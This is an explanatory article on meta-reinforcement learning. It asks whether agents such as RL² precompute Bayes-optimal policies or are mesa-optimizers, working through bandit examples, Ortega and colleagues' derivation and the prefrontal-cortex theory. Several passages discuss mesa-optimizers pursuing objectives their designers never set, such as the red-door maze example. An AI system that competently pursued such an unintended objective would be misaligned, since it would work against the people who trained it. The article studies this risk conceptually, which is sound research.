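# Meta-trained agents: precomputed Bayesian policies or mesa-optimizers?

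## Agents that learn within an episode, and what a mesa-optimizer is

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and changes its behavior to collect more of them. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its situation to an action. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, and training makes small changes to the network's weights over a very large number of attempts. Skills learned this way tend to be narrow, so a network that has mastered one game may have to learn the next almost from scratch.

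Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains agents on many related tasks so that they can learn a new one quickly. In memory-based meta-RL, the agent's weights stay fixed after training, and it adapts to a new task through its memory alone. The standard example is RL², a method from 2016. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat RL² as the first landmark among memory-based learners, in a line of work that leads to DeepMind's far larger Adaptive Agent.

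Researchers disagree about what such a network learns in training. Some think training computes in advance how to respond to each body of evidence and stores the responses in the weights. Others think the network contains its own learning algorithm, which makes it what AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer. A third group thinks that label is too strong. The disagreement matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer could competently pursue an objective that nobody gave it.

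### Training on many tasks, then freezing the weights

The two-armed bandit is a problem small enough to work through in full. A slot machine has two levers, called arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability, which the player doesn't know, and otherwise pays 0. Pulling the arm that has done better so far earns reward now (exploitation), while pulling the other may reveal that it is the better one (exploration). Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call bandits perhaps the simplest model of this tradeoff.

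Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network on this game. At the start of each episode they drew the two payout probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then held them constant for 100 pulls. The agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Its inputs before each pull were the previous arm, the resulting reward and the number of the current pull. Over 20,000 episodes, an ordinary RL algorithm adjusted the weights to raise total reward, and the hidden state was reset at the start of each episode. The experimenters then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes.

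The weights were frozen, so they could not record which arm gave more reward in a given episode. The agent still shifted toward the better arm over the episode, so it must have stored what it learned about the arms in its hidden state. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known bandit algorithms, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, which has a strong claim to optimality. The published curves average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training configurations, so they are better evidence of what this kind of training can produce than of what it usually produces.

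Wang and colleagues concluded that the recurrent network had come to implement "a second, quite separate RL procedure". When they ran the experiment without the reward input, performance fell to chance. This supports the claim that, without the reward signal, the agent has no evidence about which arm is better. It doesn't show that the trained agent pursues reward.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, arrived at nearly the same design and stated it for a wider class of tasks. Each of their tasks is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, and a reward function. The probability distribution from which training draws the tasks is the task distribution. At each step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of a run.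 The agent gets several runs at the same task, and its hidden state survives from one run to the next. It resets only when a new task arrives. (Duan and colleagues call the whole series of runs a trial and each run an episode. Wang and colleagues use "episode" for the agent's whole stretch with one task, and that usage is the simpler one to keep.)

Training here maximizes the total discounted reward over the whole stretch, which makes exploration worthwhile. In one experiment, the agent had to find a target in a randomly generated maze. The best strategy is to explore efficiently on the first run, remember where the target was, and go straight to it on later runs. A training objective that counted only the first run would not reward the network for remembering anything for the second.

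A slow process therefore changes the weights across many tasks, while a fast one changes the hidden state within a single task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls these the outer loop and the inner loop. Some other meta-RL methods use gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, in the inner loop too, so the weights change again on every new task. The designers of those methods know what the inner learning algorithm is because they wrote it, but nobody wrote the one in RL², so there is room to disagree about what it is.

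Duan and colleagues also tested their agent on bandits. With five arms and 100 pulls, it averaged 78.7 in total reward, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index and 74.7 for Thompson sampling. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9, below the Gittins index's 463.7. To find out why, they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. So the network could represent the better policy, but the outer loop had not found it. When a trained agent falls short of the ideal, the cause may be its training rather than a limit on what its memory can do.

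### What an ideal agent would do

A bandit player sees every reward but never the payout probabilities. Decision problems like this, in which something that matters stays hidden, are called partially observable Markov decision processes. Beck and colleagues show that all of meta-RL fits this pattern, with the identity of the task as the hidden part. The latest observation is therefore not enough to act well on, so a good policy has to take the history into account.

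Instead of its full history, the agent can keep a belief, which is a posterior probability distribution over which task it is in. It computes this belief with Bayes' rule from its observations and the task distribution, which acts as its prior. In the two-armed bandit, the belief depends only on how many times each arm has won and lost, regardless of order. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through the case of a uniform prior, where an arm that has won w times and lost l times has a probability of (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) of winning on the next pull. This probability is 1/2 for an untried arm and 4/6 for an arm with three wins and one loss.

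Sixty pulls can therefore be summarized by four numbers, the wins and losses of each arm. Such a summary is called a sufficient statistic because it keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the belief. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) describes the ideal bandit player the same way, with one pair of numbers per arm.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which each state combines the ordinary state of the environment with the agent's current belief. When the agent acts, the environment's next state follows the transition probabilities averaged over that belief. The observed outcome then determines the next belief through Bayes' rule, with no further randomness. A policy that chooses actions based on both the environment's state and the belief is a Bayes-adaptive policy. The one with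 the highest expected return under the task distribution is the Bayes-optimal policy.

A bandit has no changing environment state, so only the belief b remains. Write p for the probability that arm a wins on the next pull. Murphy gives the value of pulling that arm, and of the belief itself, as

Q(b, a) = p × [1 + V(b after a win on a)] + (1 − p) × V(b after a loss on a)

V(b) = the larger of the two arms' Q values, or 0 when no pulls remain.

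Working backwards from the last pull solves the whole game, and the solution takes into account the value of information. Suppose arm A has five wins and four losses, arm B is untried, and two pulls remain. A has the higher expected reward on the next pull, 6/11 against 1/2. But pulling A first yields an expected 12/11, or about 1.09, over the two pulls, while pulling B first yields 73/66, or about 1.11. If B wins, its estimate rises to 2/3 and the player pulls it again; if it loses, the player goes back to A. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore pulls B first, accepting a slightly lower expected reward on that pull in exchange for information it can use on the next.

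With one pull left, the information can't improve any later choice, so the Bayes-optimal policy chooses A. Thompson sampling draws one possible task from the belief and acts as though that task were the real one, so here it would pull the untried arm with probability 5/11, even on the last pull. It explores because it is uncertain, regardless of how many pulls remain.

The gap between Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy can be much wider outside bandits. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with an agent searching a small grid for a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal policy sweeps the possible cells systematically. Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks like this one, picks a possible goal, walks there by the shortest route, and then picks another, so it repeatedly crosses cells it has already visited. From the second 15-step run onward, the Bayes-optimal agent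 performed as well as an agent that knew the goal's location, while posterior sampling needed six runs to reach that level.

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only with respect to the agent's prior (*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, 2012). A Bayes-optimal bandit player will sometimes settle on the worse arm after an unlucky start, and it can do badly on tasks from a different distribution.

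### Why exact solutions are rare

For two arms and 100 pulls, the four counts can take about 4.6 million combinations, which an ordinary computer handles easily. For ten arms and the same number of pulls, there are more than 10²² combinations. According to Murphy, the number of combinations generally grows as the number of pulls raised to the power of twice the number of arms.

The Gittins index gets around this by computing a score for each arm separately. However, it is guaranteed to be optimal only for a player who goes on forever and discounts later rewards, not for one with a fixed number of pulls. Wang and colleagues say it is also optimal for a finite horizon, but Murphy and Duan and colleagues both state the narrower condition. So when RL² scores 78.7 against the Gittins index's 78.3, it has not beaten the Bayes-optimal policy, because by definition no policy can do that on average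 over the task distribution.

The problem gets harder beyond bandits. Zintgraf and colleagues list three difficulties: the designer usually does not know how to parameterize the unknown rewards and transitions, updating the belief is often intractable, and planning over beliefs is typically intractable even when the belief is correct. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) still describes both belief tracking and planning as typically infeasible, and still uses RL² as a baseline.

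Meta-RL avoids the exact calculation because it needs only sample tasks, not an explicit formula for the prior. Training takes a lot of computation but happens once, and each decision afterwards takes a single fast pass through the network. Computation moved into training in this way is called amortized. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the result approximates the Bayes-optimal policy if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum.

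### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The claim that a network is a mesa-optimizer is about how the network arrives at its choices, which none of this theory determines. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on a training objective, and so is a planning program that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and picks the one that scores best.

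The search through weights might sometimes find a network that is itself an optimizer. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word meant as the opposite of "meta". The base objective is the criterion used in training, which in RL is usually expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its own search. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion led to good performance in training.

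*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the toy example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would produce the same behavior in the training mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

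The definition contains two separate requirements:

- **Run-time search.** While it acts, the system generates candidate actions or plans and compares them.
- **A represented objective.** Something inside the system encodes the standard by which it ranks the candidates.

A system that lacks either one is not a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, however well it performs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very effectively but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. A system can be the product of optimization without being an optimizer, and whether it is one depends on its internal structure, not its behavior.

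"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from a system's behavior alone. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, so having one doesn't make a system an optimizer. A trained bandit agent acts much as though it wanted reward, but its behavior doesn't show whether anything in the network represents reward as something to maximize.

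Two hypothetical bandit programs show that an optimizer and a non-optimizer can behave identically. A lookup program stores the precomputed best arm for each of the 4.6 million combinations of counts. On each pull it updates four counts and reads off an arm. A look-ahead program stores no answers. On each pull it works through the possible futures, adds up the expected reward and takes the arm with the higher total. Given the same rule for ties, the two programs make the same choice in every situation. Both adapt to new arms, and both will pull an unpromising arm to gain information, but only the look-ahead program is an optimizer. The adaptation with frozen weights demonstrated in the 2016 experiments is therefore compatible with either a precomputed policy or a mesa-optimizer.

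Optimization can happen during training, which yields a network of finely tuned heuristics, or inside the network at run time. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect one or the other. In their simple model, training has to divide its effort among N kinds of situation, while a search at run time can put all of its effort into the current one. The larger N is, the greater the advantage of learning to search. Memory also favors learned search, because a recurrent network can carry intermediate results from step to step. Pressure to compute quickly favors heuristics.

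The model assumes that each situation needs a completely distinct policy. Bandits do not fit that assumption, because one rule defined on four counts and the number of pulls left works for every pair of arms. Meta-RL has both the variety of tasks and the memory, but these are not enough for the model to predict mesa-optimizers here.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the work of Wang and colleagues and RL² as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers, but they don't say that either agent is one. They also concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that networks are hard to interpret, and later writers have disputed how much internal comparison should count as search. Deciding whether a meta-trained agent is a mesa-optimizer still means looking inside it to check two requirements. It must generate and compare alternatives when it chooses an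 action, rather than apply a response that training has already computed, and its hidden state or weights must represent an objective by which it could rank those alternatives.

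## The view that meta-training precomputes a Bayesian policy

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) makes the main theoretical case that training works out the agent's responses in advance. It argues that a network with memory, trained well enough on many tasks, ends up behaving as a Bayesian would, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. Jane Wang and Zeb Kurth-Nelson, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier described their 2016 bandit agent as a second RL procedure. The two descriptions don't obviously conflict, since training can work out in advance a procedure for learning within an episode.

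The argument starts with prediction, where nothing the network does affects what it sees next, and then moves on to action.

### A loss that leaves out the task

A predictor sees a sequence one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Before each sequence, the experimenter draws a task θ from the task distribution P(θ). The task might be a coin with a particular bias, which then generates the sequence τ. The predictor never learns θ. Its strategy π assigns a probability to every sequence, and its loss on a sequence is −log π(τ), which is small when it gave a high probability to what actually happened. The expected loss is then

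expected loss = Σ over θ of P(θ) × [Σ over τ of P(τ | θ) × (−log π(τ))].

The loss term depends on τ but not on θ, so the order of the two sums doesn't matter. For each sequence, the contributions of the different tasks add up to a single number, P(τ) = Σ over θ of P(θ) × P(τ | θ), which is how often that sequence turns up in training as a whole. What remains is

expected loss = −Σ over τ of P(τ) × log π(τ).

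This is the cross-entropy of π relative to P, which is smallest when π = P, a standard result in information theory. The best predictor therefore gives each sequence its probability under the mixture of all the tasks.

A mixture may sound like a fixed average that never adapts, but Ortega and colleagues point out that it does adapt. Write h for the history so far and x for the next symbol. Conditioning the mixture on the history gives

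P(x | h) = Σ over θ of P(θ | h) × P(x | θ, h).

This is called the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the tasks' predictions using the weights P(θ | h). These weights are the belief, and they change with every new symbol.

A network could learn to make Bayesian predictions without doing explicit inference. Suppose there are only two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time, and each training sequence uses one of them with equal probability. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 will begin with heads, 400 of them from the heads-biased coin and 100 from the tails-biased one. In those 500 sequences, the next toss will be heads about 340 times (320 from the heads-biased coin and 20 from the other). A network that learns what tends to follow an opening head will therefore predict heads with probability 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After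 one head, the probability that the coin is heads-biased is 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The training data already contain the results of Bayesian updating, because sequences that share a history come from the various tasks in the proportions that Bayes' rule would assign. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning a hard probabilistic inference problem into a regression problem, the kind of curve fitting that neural networks do well.

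### The training loop and what it assumes

Training replaces the exact sums with samples. For each sequence, the procedure draws a new task and resets the network's memory to a fixed state. At each step, the network receives the previous symbol and its memory, then outputs a prediction and an updated memory. The task then generates the actual symbol, and the total loss increases by −log of the probability the network gave that symbol. After a batch of sequences, an optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, and the loop repeats until the predictor stops improving.

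If there are many sequences and the network reaches the minimum of this loss, its outputs approximate the posterior predictive distribution. It can then adapt to a new coin without changing its weights.

The conclusion depends on several conditions. The network must be able to represent the optimal predictor, which requires enough memory to hold a sufficient statistic of the history. The task distribution must include the real task. The starting memory must be the same for every sequence. If it varied with the task, it could carry information about which task was coming, and the network could do better by using that information than by averaging over all the tasks.

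The result also assumes that training finds the minimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Whether it does depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the tasks. Even if it does, the result covers only histories that are reasonably probable in training. The derivation doesn't guarantee how the network will respond to a sequence longer than any in the training data, or to a combination of memory and input that never came up. In those cases, the response depends on how well the network generalizes.

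Meta-learning can also happen when nobody has set up separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a predictor with a finite number of memory states that learns from one endless stream of data, so it must return to at least one of those states repeatedly. Each stretch between two visits then works like a separate training sequence with a fixed starting memory, and the hidden condition of the data source at the start of the stretch serves as the task. No designer has chosen the task distribution, and it is hard to control what the network learns to adapt to. They mention this difficulty as an open problem for AI safety.

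### The coin predictor as a counting machine

The derivation also implies that if the network predicts optimally, its memory must retain everything about the past that affects the optimal prediction, because its prediction can depend on the past only through that memory.

Suppose the experimenter draws the coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1. The numbers of heads and tails so far are then a sufficient statistic, and the optimal prediction is

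P(heads) = (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

This is the same formula as for a bandit arm with a uniform prior. An ideal predictor starts at the counts (0, 0) and predicts heads with probability 1/2. After a head, it moves to (1, 0) and predicts heads with probability 2/3. If a tail follows, it moves to (1, 1) and predicts 1/2 again. It would also have reached (1, 1) if the tail had come first.

Computer scientists call a device like this a state machine. It has a set of states, a rule for moving between them when an input arrives, and an output that depends on the state. In a trained network, the memory holds the current state, and the weights hold the rule and the outputs. The policy is "precomputed" in the sense that training has already determined how to update the state and what to predict from it. The agent still learns after training ends, by updating its state after every toss.

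Merging histories with the same counts makes the problem much smaller. Ten or fewer tosses can produce 2,047 histories, counting the empty one, but only 66 different pairs of counts. In the worst case, no two histories are equivalent, and the number of separate responses to learn grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A policy is therefore much easier to precompute when the task distribution has a compact sufficient statistic.

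Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with 20 memory cells on this task, using 100,000 sequences of ten tosses each. When they projected its memory states onto two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the ideal machine's. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is one picture of one network on a very simple task. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* later reported quantitative tests on a range of tasks.

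The theory doesn't require such a neat grid, however, because the loss depends only on the network's predictions and not on how it organizes its memory. A network could keep "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" as two separate states, as long as it predicted 1/2 from both, and two training runs with different random starting weights can produce different machines. A memory that stored every toss in order would also be a sufficient statistic, though the network would then have to count the tosses each time it made a prediction. So the derivation shows that the memory must contain the information needed for the belief, but not that the memory is laid out like a belief.

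### From prediction to action

A coin predictor sees the right answer after every toss, but a bandit player never sees it because the reward from one arm doesn't reveal which arm was better. Ortega and colleagues describe two training signals that could replace the right answer, and the two lead to different agents.

One is an expert. Suppose that in every training task an expert who knows the payout probabilities is available and would always pull the better arm. The network plays the game, and training penalizes it for the difference between its own action probabilities and the expert's. Since the network doesn't know which task it is in, the best it can do is to average the expert's choices over its belief:

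π(a | h) = Σ over θ of P(θ | h) × P(expert chooses a | θ, h).

In a bandit, this is the probability that arm a is the better one. An agent that draws its action from these probabilities behaves exactly like a Thompson sampler, but it never draws a task, because a single pass through the network gives the probabilities directly.

During this training, the agent has to choose the actions itself. If its history consisted of the expert's pulls, the network would learn that an arm is probably good because the expert pulled it. When playing alone, it would make the same inference from its own pulls, so one arbitrary choice could lead it to treat that arm as the better one. Ortega and colleagues prevent this by treating past actions as causal interventions, so that the rewards count as evidence about the task but the agent's own choices do not.

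In tasks that need a long series of coordinated actions, the agent also risks imitating one expert at one step and a different expert at the next. The suggested remedy is to update the belief less often, for instance only at the end of each run.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar agent with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer reads the whole record of past actions and rewards instead of carrying a hidden state forward. They trained theirs on records of play from five-armed bandits to predict the best arm. The arms in each record were pulled at randomly chosen frequencies, so the choices didn't reveal which arm was best. On new bandits the transformer explored about as well as standard hand-designed algorithms, though its training had never rewarded exploration.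 It explored because it was uncertain about which arm was best. When the record is empty, every arm is about equally likely to be the best, so the predictions are spread over all of them, and they concentrate as evidence comes in.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their agent is equivalent to posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the equivalent procedure as forming a posterior over tasks, sampling a task from it, and following the optimal policy for that task. The network need not carry out these three steps internally. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a posterior sampler by its action probabilities alone. An agent qualifies if, for some prior and some fixed rule for acting in each task, averaging the rule over the posterior reproduces the agent's action probabilities.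 An agent can meet this condition without representing any task explicitly. The transformers that Chen, Du and colleagues trained failed tests of even this behavioral condition.

The other training signal is reward, which RL² and the agent of Wang and colleagues learned from. The relevant quantity is again the value Q of an action, but given the history h instead of an explicit belief. In the version Ortega and colleagues describe, the network estimates this value for each action. Training moves the estimate toward the reward just received plus the network's estimate for the next step. Squared error is smallest at the average, and the network cannot distinguish tasks that have produced the same history, so the estimate settles on the average return over those tasks. The agent acts at random at first, then increasingly favors the actions with the highest estimates as training goes on. Methods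 that adjust the action probabilities directly can reach the same solution.

An agent can learn the value of information from reward but not from imitating an expert, because the expert already knows the task and never acts to find something out. Reward summed over a whole episode reflects that value, so under the assumptions of the derivation, an agent trained on it will approximate the Bayes-optimal policy rather than Thompson sampling. This fits the 2016 bandit results, in which both RL² and the agent of Wang and colleagues did better than Thompson sampling.

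The argument is weaker for agents that learn from reward than for those that learn to predict. In prediction, the data come from a fixed distribution and the target is a fixed function of the history. An agent that learns from reward generates its own data, and the value of its current action depends on later choices that training is still changing. Ortega and colleagues say that learning a Bayes-optimal policy is "far more challenging" than learning Thompson sampling, and that the schedule for moving from random to deliberate choices usually has to be found by trial and error.

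### Two pulls, worked through

A game with only two pulls can distinguish these agents. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The other arm's reward probability is unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

An agent that stays with the known arm expects 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.

An agent that tries the unknown arm first expects 1/2 from that pull. If it wins, which happens half the time, its estimate for the arm rises to 2/3 and it pulls the arm again. If it loses, the estimate falls to 1/3 and it goes back to the known arm. In total it expects

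1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.55 = 1.108.

Trying the unknown arm costs 0.05 on the first pull and gains about 0.058 on the second.

| Agent | Probability of trying the unknown arm first | Expected reward over both pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1.100 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.45 | 1.074 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1 | 1.108 |

The greedy agent always pulls the arm with the higher estimated payout. Since 0.55 is more than 0.5, it pulls the known arm, learns nothing about the unknown one, and faces the same comparison on the next pull. It would therefore never try the unknown arm, however long the game lasted. *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (Duff and Barto, 1996) discusses the more general problem that an agent acting on its current best estimates may never collect the evidence that would correct them.

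The Thompson sampler tries the unknown arm with probability 0.45, the probability that a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is greater than 0.55. It does worse than the greedy agent here because it also randomizes on the last pull. Even after a win on the unknown arm, it goes back to the known one about 30% of the time. In a longer game, the Thompson sampler does better than the greedy agent. Over 100 pulls, the greedy agent averages 55 wins, while an agent told at the start which arm is better would average about 65. A Thompson sampler can recover much of that difference because it tries the unknown arm.

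A single number can replace the Bayes-optimal agent's whole calculation for the first pull. If k is the known arm's payout probability, the optimal rule is to try the unknown arm when k is less than 5/9, or about 0.556. When k is between 1/2 and 2/3, staying with the known arm is worth 2k and trying the unknown arm first is worth 5/6 + k/2, and these are equal at k = 5/9. Below 1/2, the unknown arm is the better first pull. Above 2/3, the known arm is better, since even a win would not make the unknown arm worth pulling again.

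An agent that has stored 5/9 doesn't need to consider what would happen after a win or a loss. It compares 0.55 with 5/9 (about 0.556) and pulls the unknown arm. The value of information was worked out before the game began, although an observer might think the agent had worked it out during play.

Duff and Barto define the Gittins index of an arm as the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that a player can get by pulling the arm for a while and then stopping. The same calculation, without discounting, gives the threshold in the two-pull game. A player who pulls the unknown arm and gives up on it after a loss earns 5/6 on average over an average of 1.5 pulls, a ratio of 5/9. The threshold therefore depends on the unknown arm and the number of pulls left, but not on the known arm's reward.

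*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* used precomputed Gittins indices for its ideal bandit players, so those players didn't look ahead while they acted, either.

With two pulls, the best plan is simply to stay after a win and leave after a loss, but this rule fails in longer games. An unknown arm with five wins and one loss has an estimated payout of 6/8, so one loss is no reason to leave it for an arm that pays 0.55. Longer games also have more thresholds. For an untried arm, the threshold is 1/2 with one pull left, 5/9 with two, and 13/22 (about 0.59) with three. If the arm has already won once and two pulls remain, it is 0.7. A network that plays the full game well needs something equivalent to a threshold for every combination of wins, losses and remaining pulls, but these thresholds change smoothly enough that it could approximate them without storing each one.

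### What it means to compile a learning strategy

The problem of balancing exploration and exploitation was solved in principle long before anyone trained networks on it. Duff and Barto credit Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, who published the method of working backwards in 1959. The obstacle was the amount of computation that larger problems required.

Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, proposed computing an optimal learning strategy approximately and in advance. The dissertation treats how to learn well as a "meta-problem" and defines the best strategy relative to a distribution of environments that the agent is likely to meet. Its methods use simulated experience and function approximators, a class that includes neural networks. One method uses gradients to improve policies represented as finite-state machines, which is close to the picture Ortega and colleagues reached 17 years later.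 The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes Duff's description of the approach as "'compiling' an optimal learning strategy, which can then be 'loaded' into an agent".

Compiling a program translates it once into a form that a machine can run quickly. In the two-pull game, the source program is the calculation over wins and losses, and the compiled version is the comparison with 5/9. The essay uses the word "amortized" rather than "cached" for this. A cache would store separate answers for known arms that pay 0.55 and 0.56, and would have no answer for a payout that never came up. The threshold is a single comparison that works for any payout. The essay's own example is a maze with two arms in which the reward occasionally switches sides. An agent could reason through every possible sequence of observations, but training might instead leave it with a rule to count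 recent failures and change sides after a certain number.

Memory-based meta-RL precomputes more than Duff's approach did. Duff kept a complete Bayesian model of the agent's uncertainty and approximated the policy built on it. RL² isn't given such a model, so training has to produce both the rule for updating the memory and the rule for acting on it. RL² isn't given an explicit prior either, but according to de Vries and colleagues, fully successful training gives a policy that is Bayes-optimal for a prior biased toward the training environments.

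Precomputing the policy moves computation from run time to training, and can require much more of it. In the two-pull game with a known arm at 0.55, the right first pull is better by only 0.008, while the total reward varies from one episode to the next by about 0.7. Someone comparing average rewards would need roughly 60,000 episodes of each choice before the difference reached two standard errors, although they could calculate it by hand in a minute. A network doesn't have to learn each case separately, so it may need far fewer episodes near any particular threshold, but the incentive to get such close decisions right is still very weak. The assumption that training reaches the minimum is least plausible for these decisions, where a mistake also loses the least reward.

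Duff's image of a compiled program doesn't rule out mesa-optimization, because a compiled program can still do a lot of computation when it runs. A chess engine, for example, is a compiled program that searches through millions of positions before it moves. For the two-pull game, training can replace the look-ahead with one stored number. Where a task distribution allows no such shortcut, the best policy that a network of limited size can represent might be one that performs the look-ahead when it runs. Ortega and colleagues' derivation would apply to that network too, since the expected loss depends only on what the network outputs after each history, not on how it computes that output.

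## The view that learning in activations is already mesa-optimization

Some researchers think a network that learns within an episode already counts as a mesa-optimizer, even if nobody has found a search process inside it. They reason that a reinforcement learning algorithm is an optimizer, so a network that develops one must be an optimizer too. Much of the evidence they cite comes from a theory about the brain.

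### One learning algorithm gives rise to another

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the prefrontal cortex learns in the same way as the bandit agents of 2016. In the standard account, dopamine signals how much better or worse a reward was than expected, and this signal gradually changes the connections between neurons. The theory adds that, over many tasks, dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to work as a learning system of its own. Fast learning then takes place in the activity of its neurons rather than in their connections.

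The theory assumes that the prefrontal cortex and the regions linked to it form a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards, that a simple reward-driven algorithm adjusts its connections, and that the environment presents a series of related tasks. When all three conditions hold, Wang and colleagues argue, "one learning algorithm gives rise to a second, more efficient learning algorithm". They call the second algorithm a full RL procedure because it balances exploration against exploitation, keeps an estimate of value and gradually adjusts its policy.

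To test the theory, they trained recurrent networks on tasks from animal and human experiments, then froze the weights. One simulation used a bandit whose payout probabilities alternated between stable and volatile periods. The network gave more weight to recent outcomes in the volatile periods, as people do, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility. Its effective learning rate within an episode was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train the weights. The two rates measure different things (how far a choice preference moves after one outcome, and how far a weight moves after one training update), but they show that the learning within an episode is not a copy of the process that trained the weights.

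The result closest to planning comes from the two-step task, in which the player chooses between two actions. The first usually leads to state S1 and the second to state S2, but each leads to the other state 20% of the time. The state reached then gives a reward with a probability that changes occasionally. Suppose the player takes the first action, lands in S2 by the unlikely transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which only links actions to rewards, becomes more likely to repeat the first action. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of the transitions and switches to the second action, which is more likely to lead to S2.

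The trained network switched, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. In one trained network that Wang and colleagues analyzed in detail, the prediction errors of a model-based algorithm explained 89% of the variance in the network's prediction errors, while those of a model-free algorithm explained almost none.

In another version, the experimenters gave the network the prediction error as an input in place of the reward, and artificially raised or lowered that error after certain choices. The network's preferences shifted accordingly, with its weights still frozen, so the prediction error was causing the learning in the network's activity.

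A later experiment on mice supports the biological half of the theory. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023) trained mice on a task in which the better choice kept reversing, and over many sessions they became better at adapting to the reversals. This improvement required a particular kind of change in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. Expert mice no longer needed that kind of change to learn from one trial to the next, but shutting down the region's activity still impaired their learning. We would expect these results if slow changes in the connections build a faster learner that runs in the activity.

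### From a learned learner to a mesa-optimizer

In 2020, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, described this result as a relatively clear example of a mesa-optimizer. The post drew on an interview with Matt Botvinick, who led the group at DeepMind. The group had not set out to build a learner inside a network, and one emerged under very general conditions, so the post took the result as tentative evidence that training tends strongly toward mesa-optimization. If the theory of the prefrontal cortex is right, human brains would be another example. Critics replied that you can't tell from a good bandit player's behavior whether it searches.

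The post's reasoning has some support in the original definition, since Hubinger and colleagues count machine learning's own learning algorithms as optimizers. The network's weights contain a learning algorithm produced by a base optimizer, so it seems to follow that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

But "learning algorithm" has two meanings here. It can mean any procedure that improves with experience, and the experiments show that the trained networks have one. It can also mean a procedure that tries out parameters or policies and keeps the ones that score well. Only the second kind is an optimizer in the 2019 sense, and a procedure can improve with experience without being one.

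One of the 2018 experiments illustrates the gap. Wang and colleagues trained a network on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always added to 1, so a loss on the left arm was as much evidence for the right arm as a win on the right. This network found the better arm faster than one trained on independent arms. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the learned algorithm exploits the structure of its task, which it clearly does.

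But the Bayes-optimal policy for that task is simple. If neither arm is favored in advance, the agent can keep a single tally, adding 1 after a win on the left or a loss on the right and subtracting 1 after the other two outcomes. It pulls the left arm when the tally is positive and the right arm when it is negative. Both arms are equally informative, so the agent has no reason to explore by pulling the worse-looking one. An agent that follows this rule learns within the episode, adapts to new bandits and exploits the structure of the task, yet it doesn't compare policies or look ahead.

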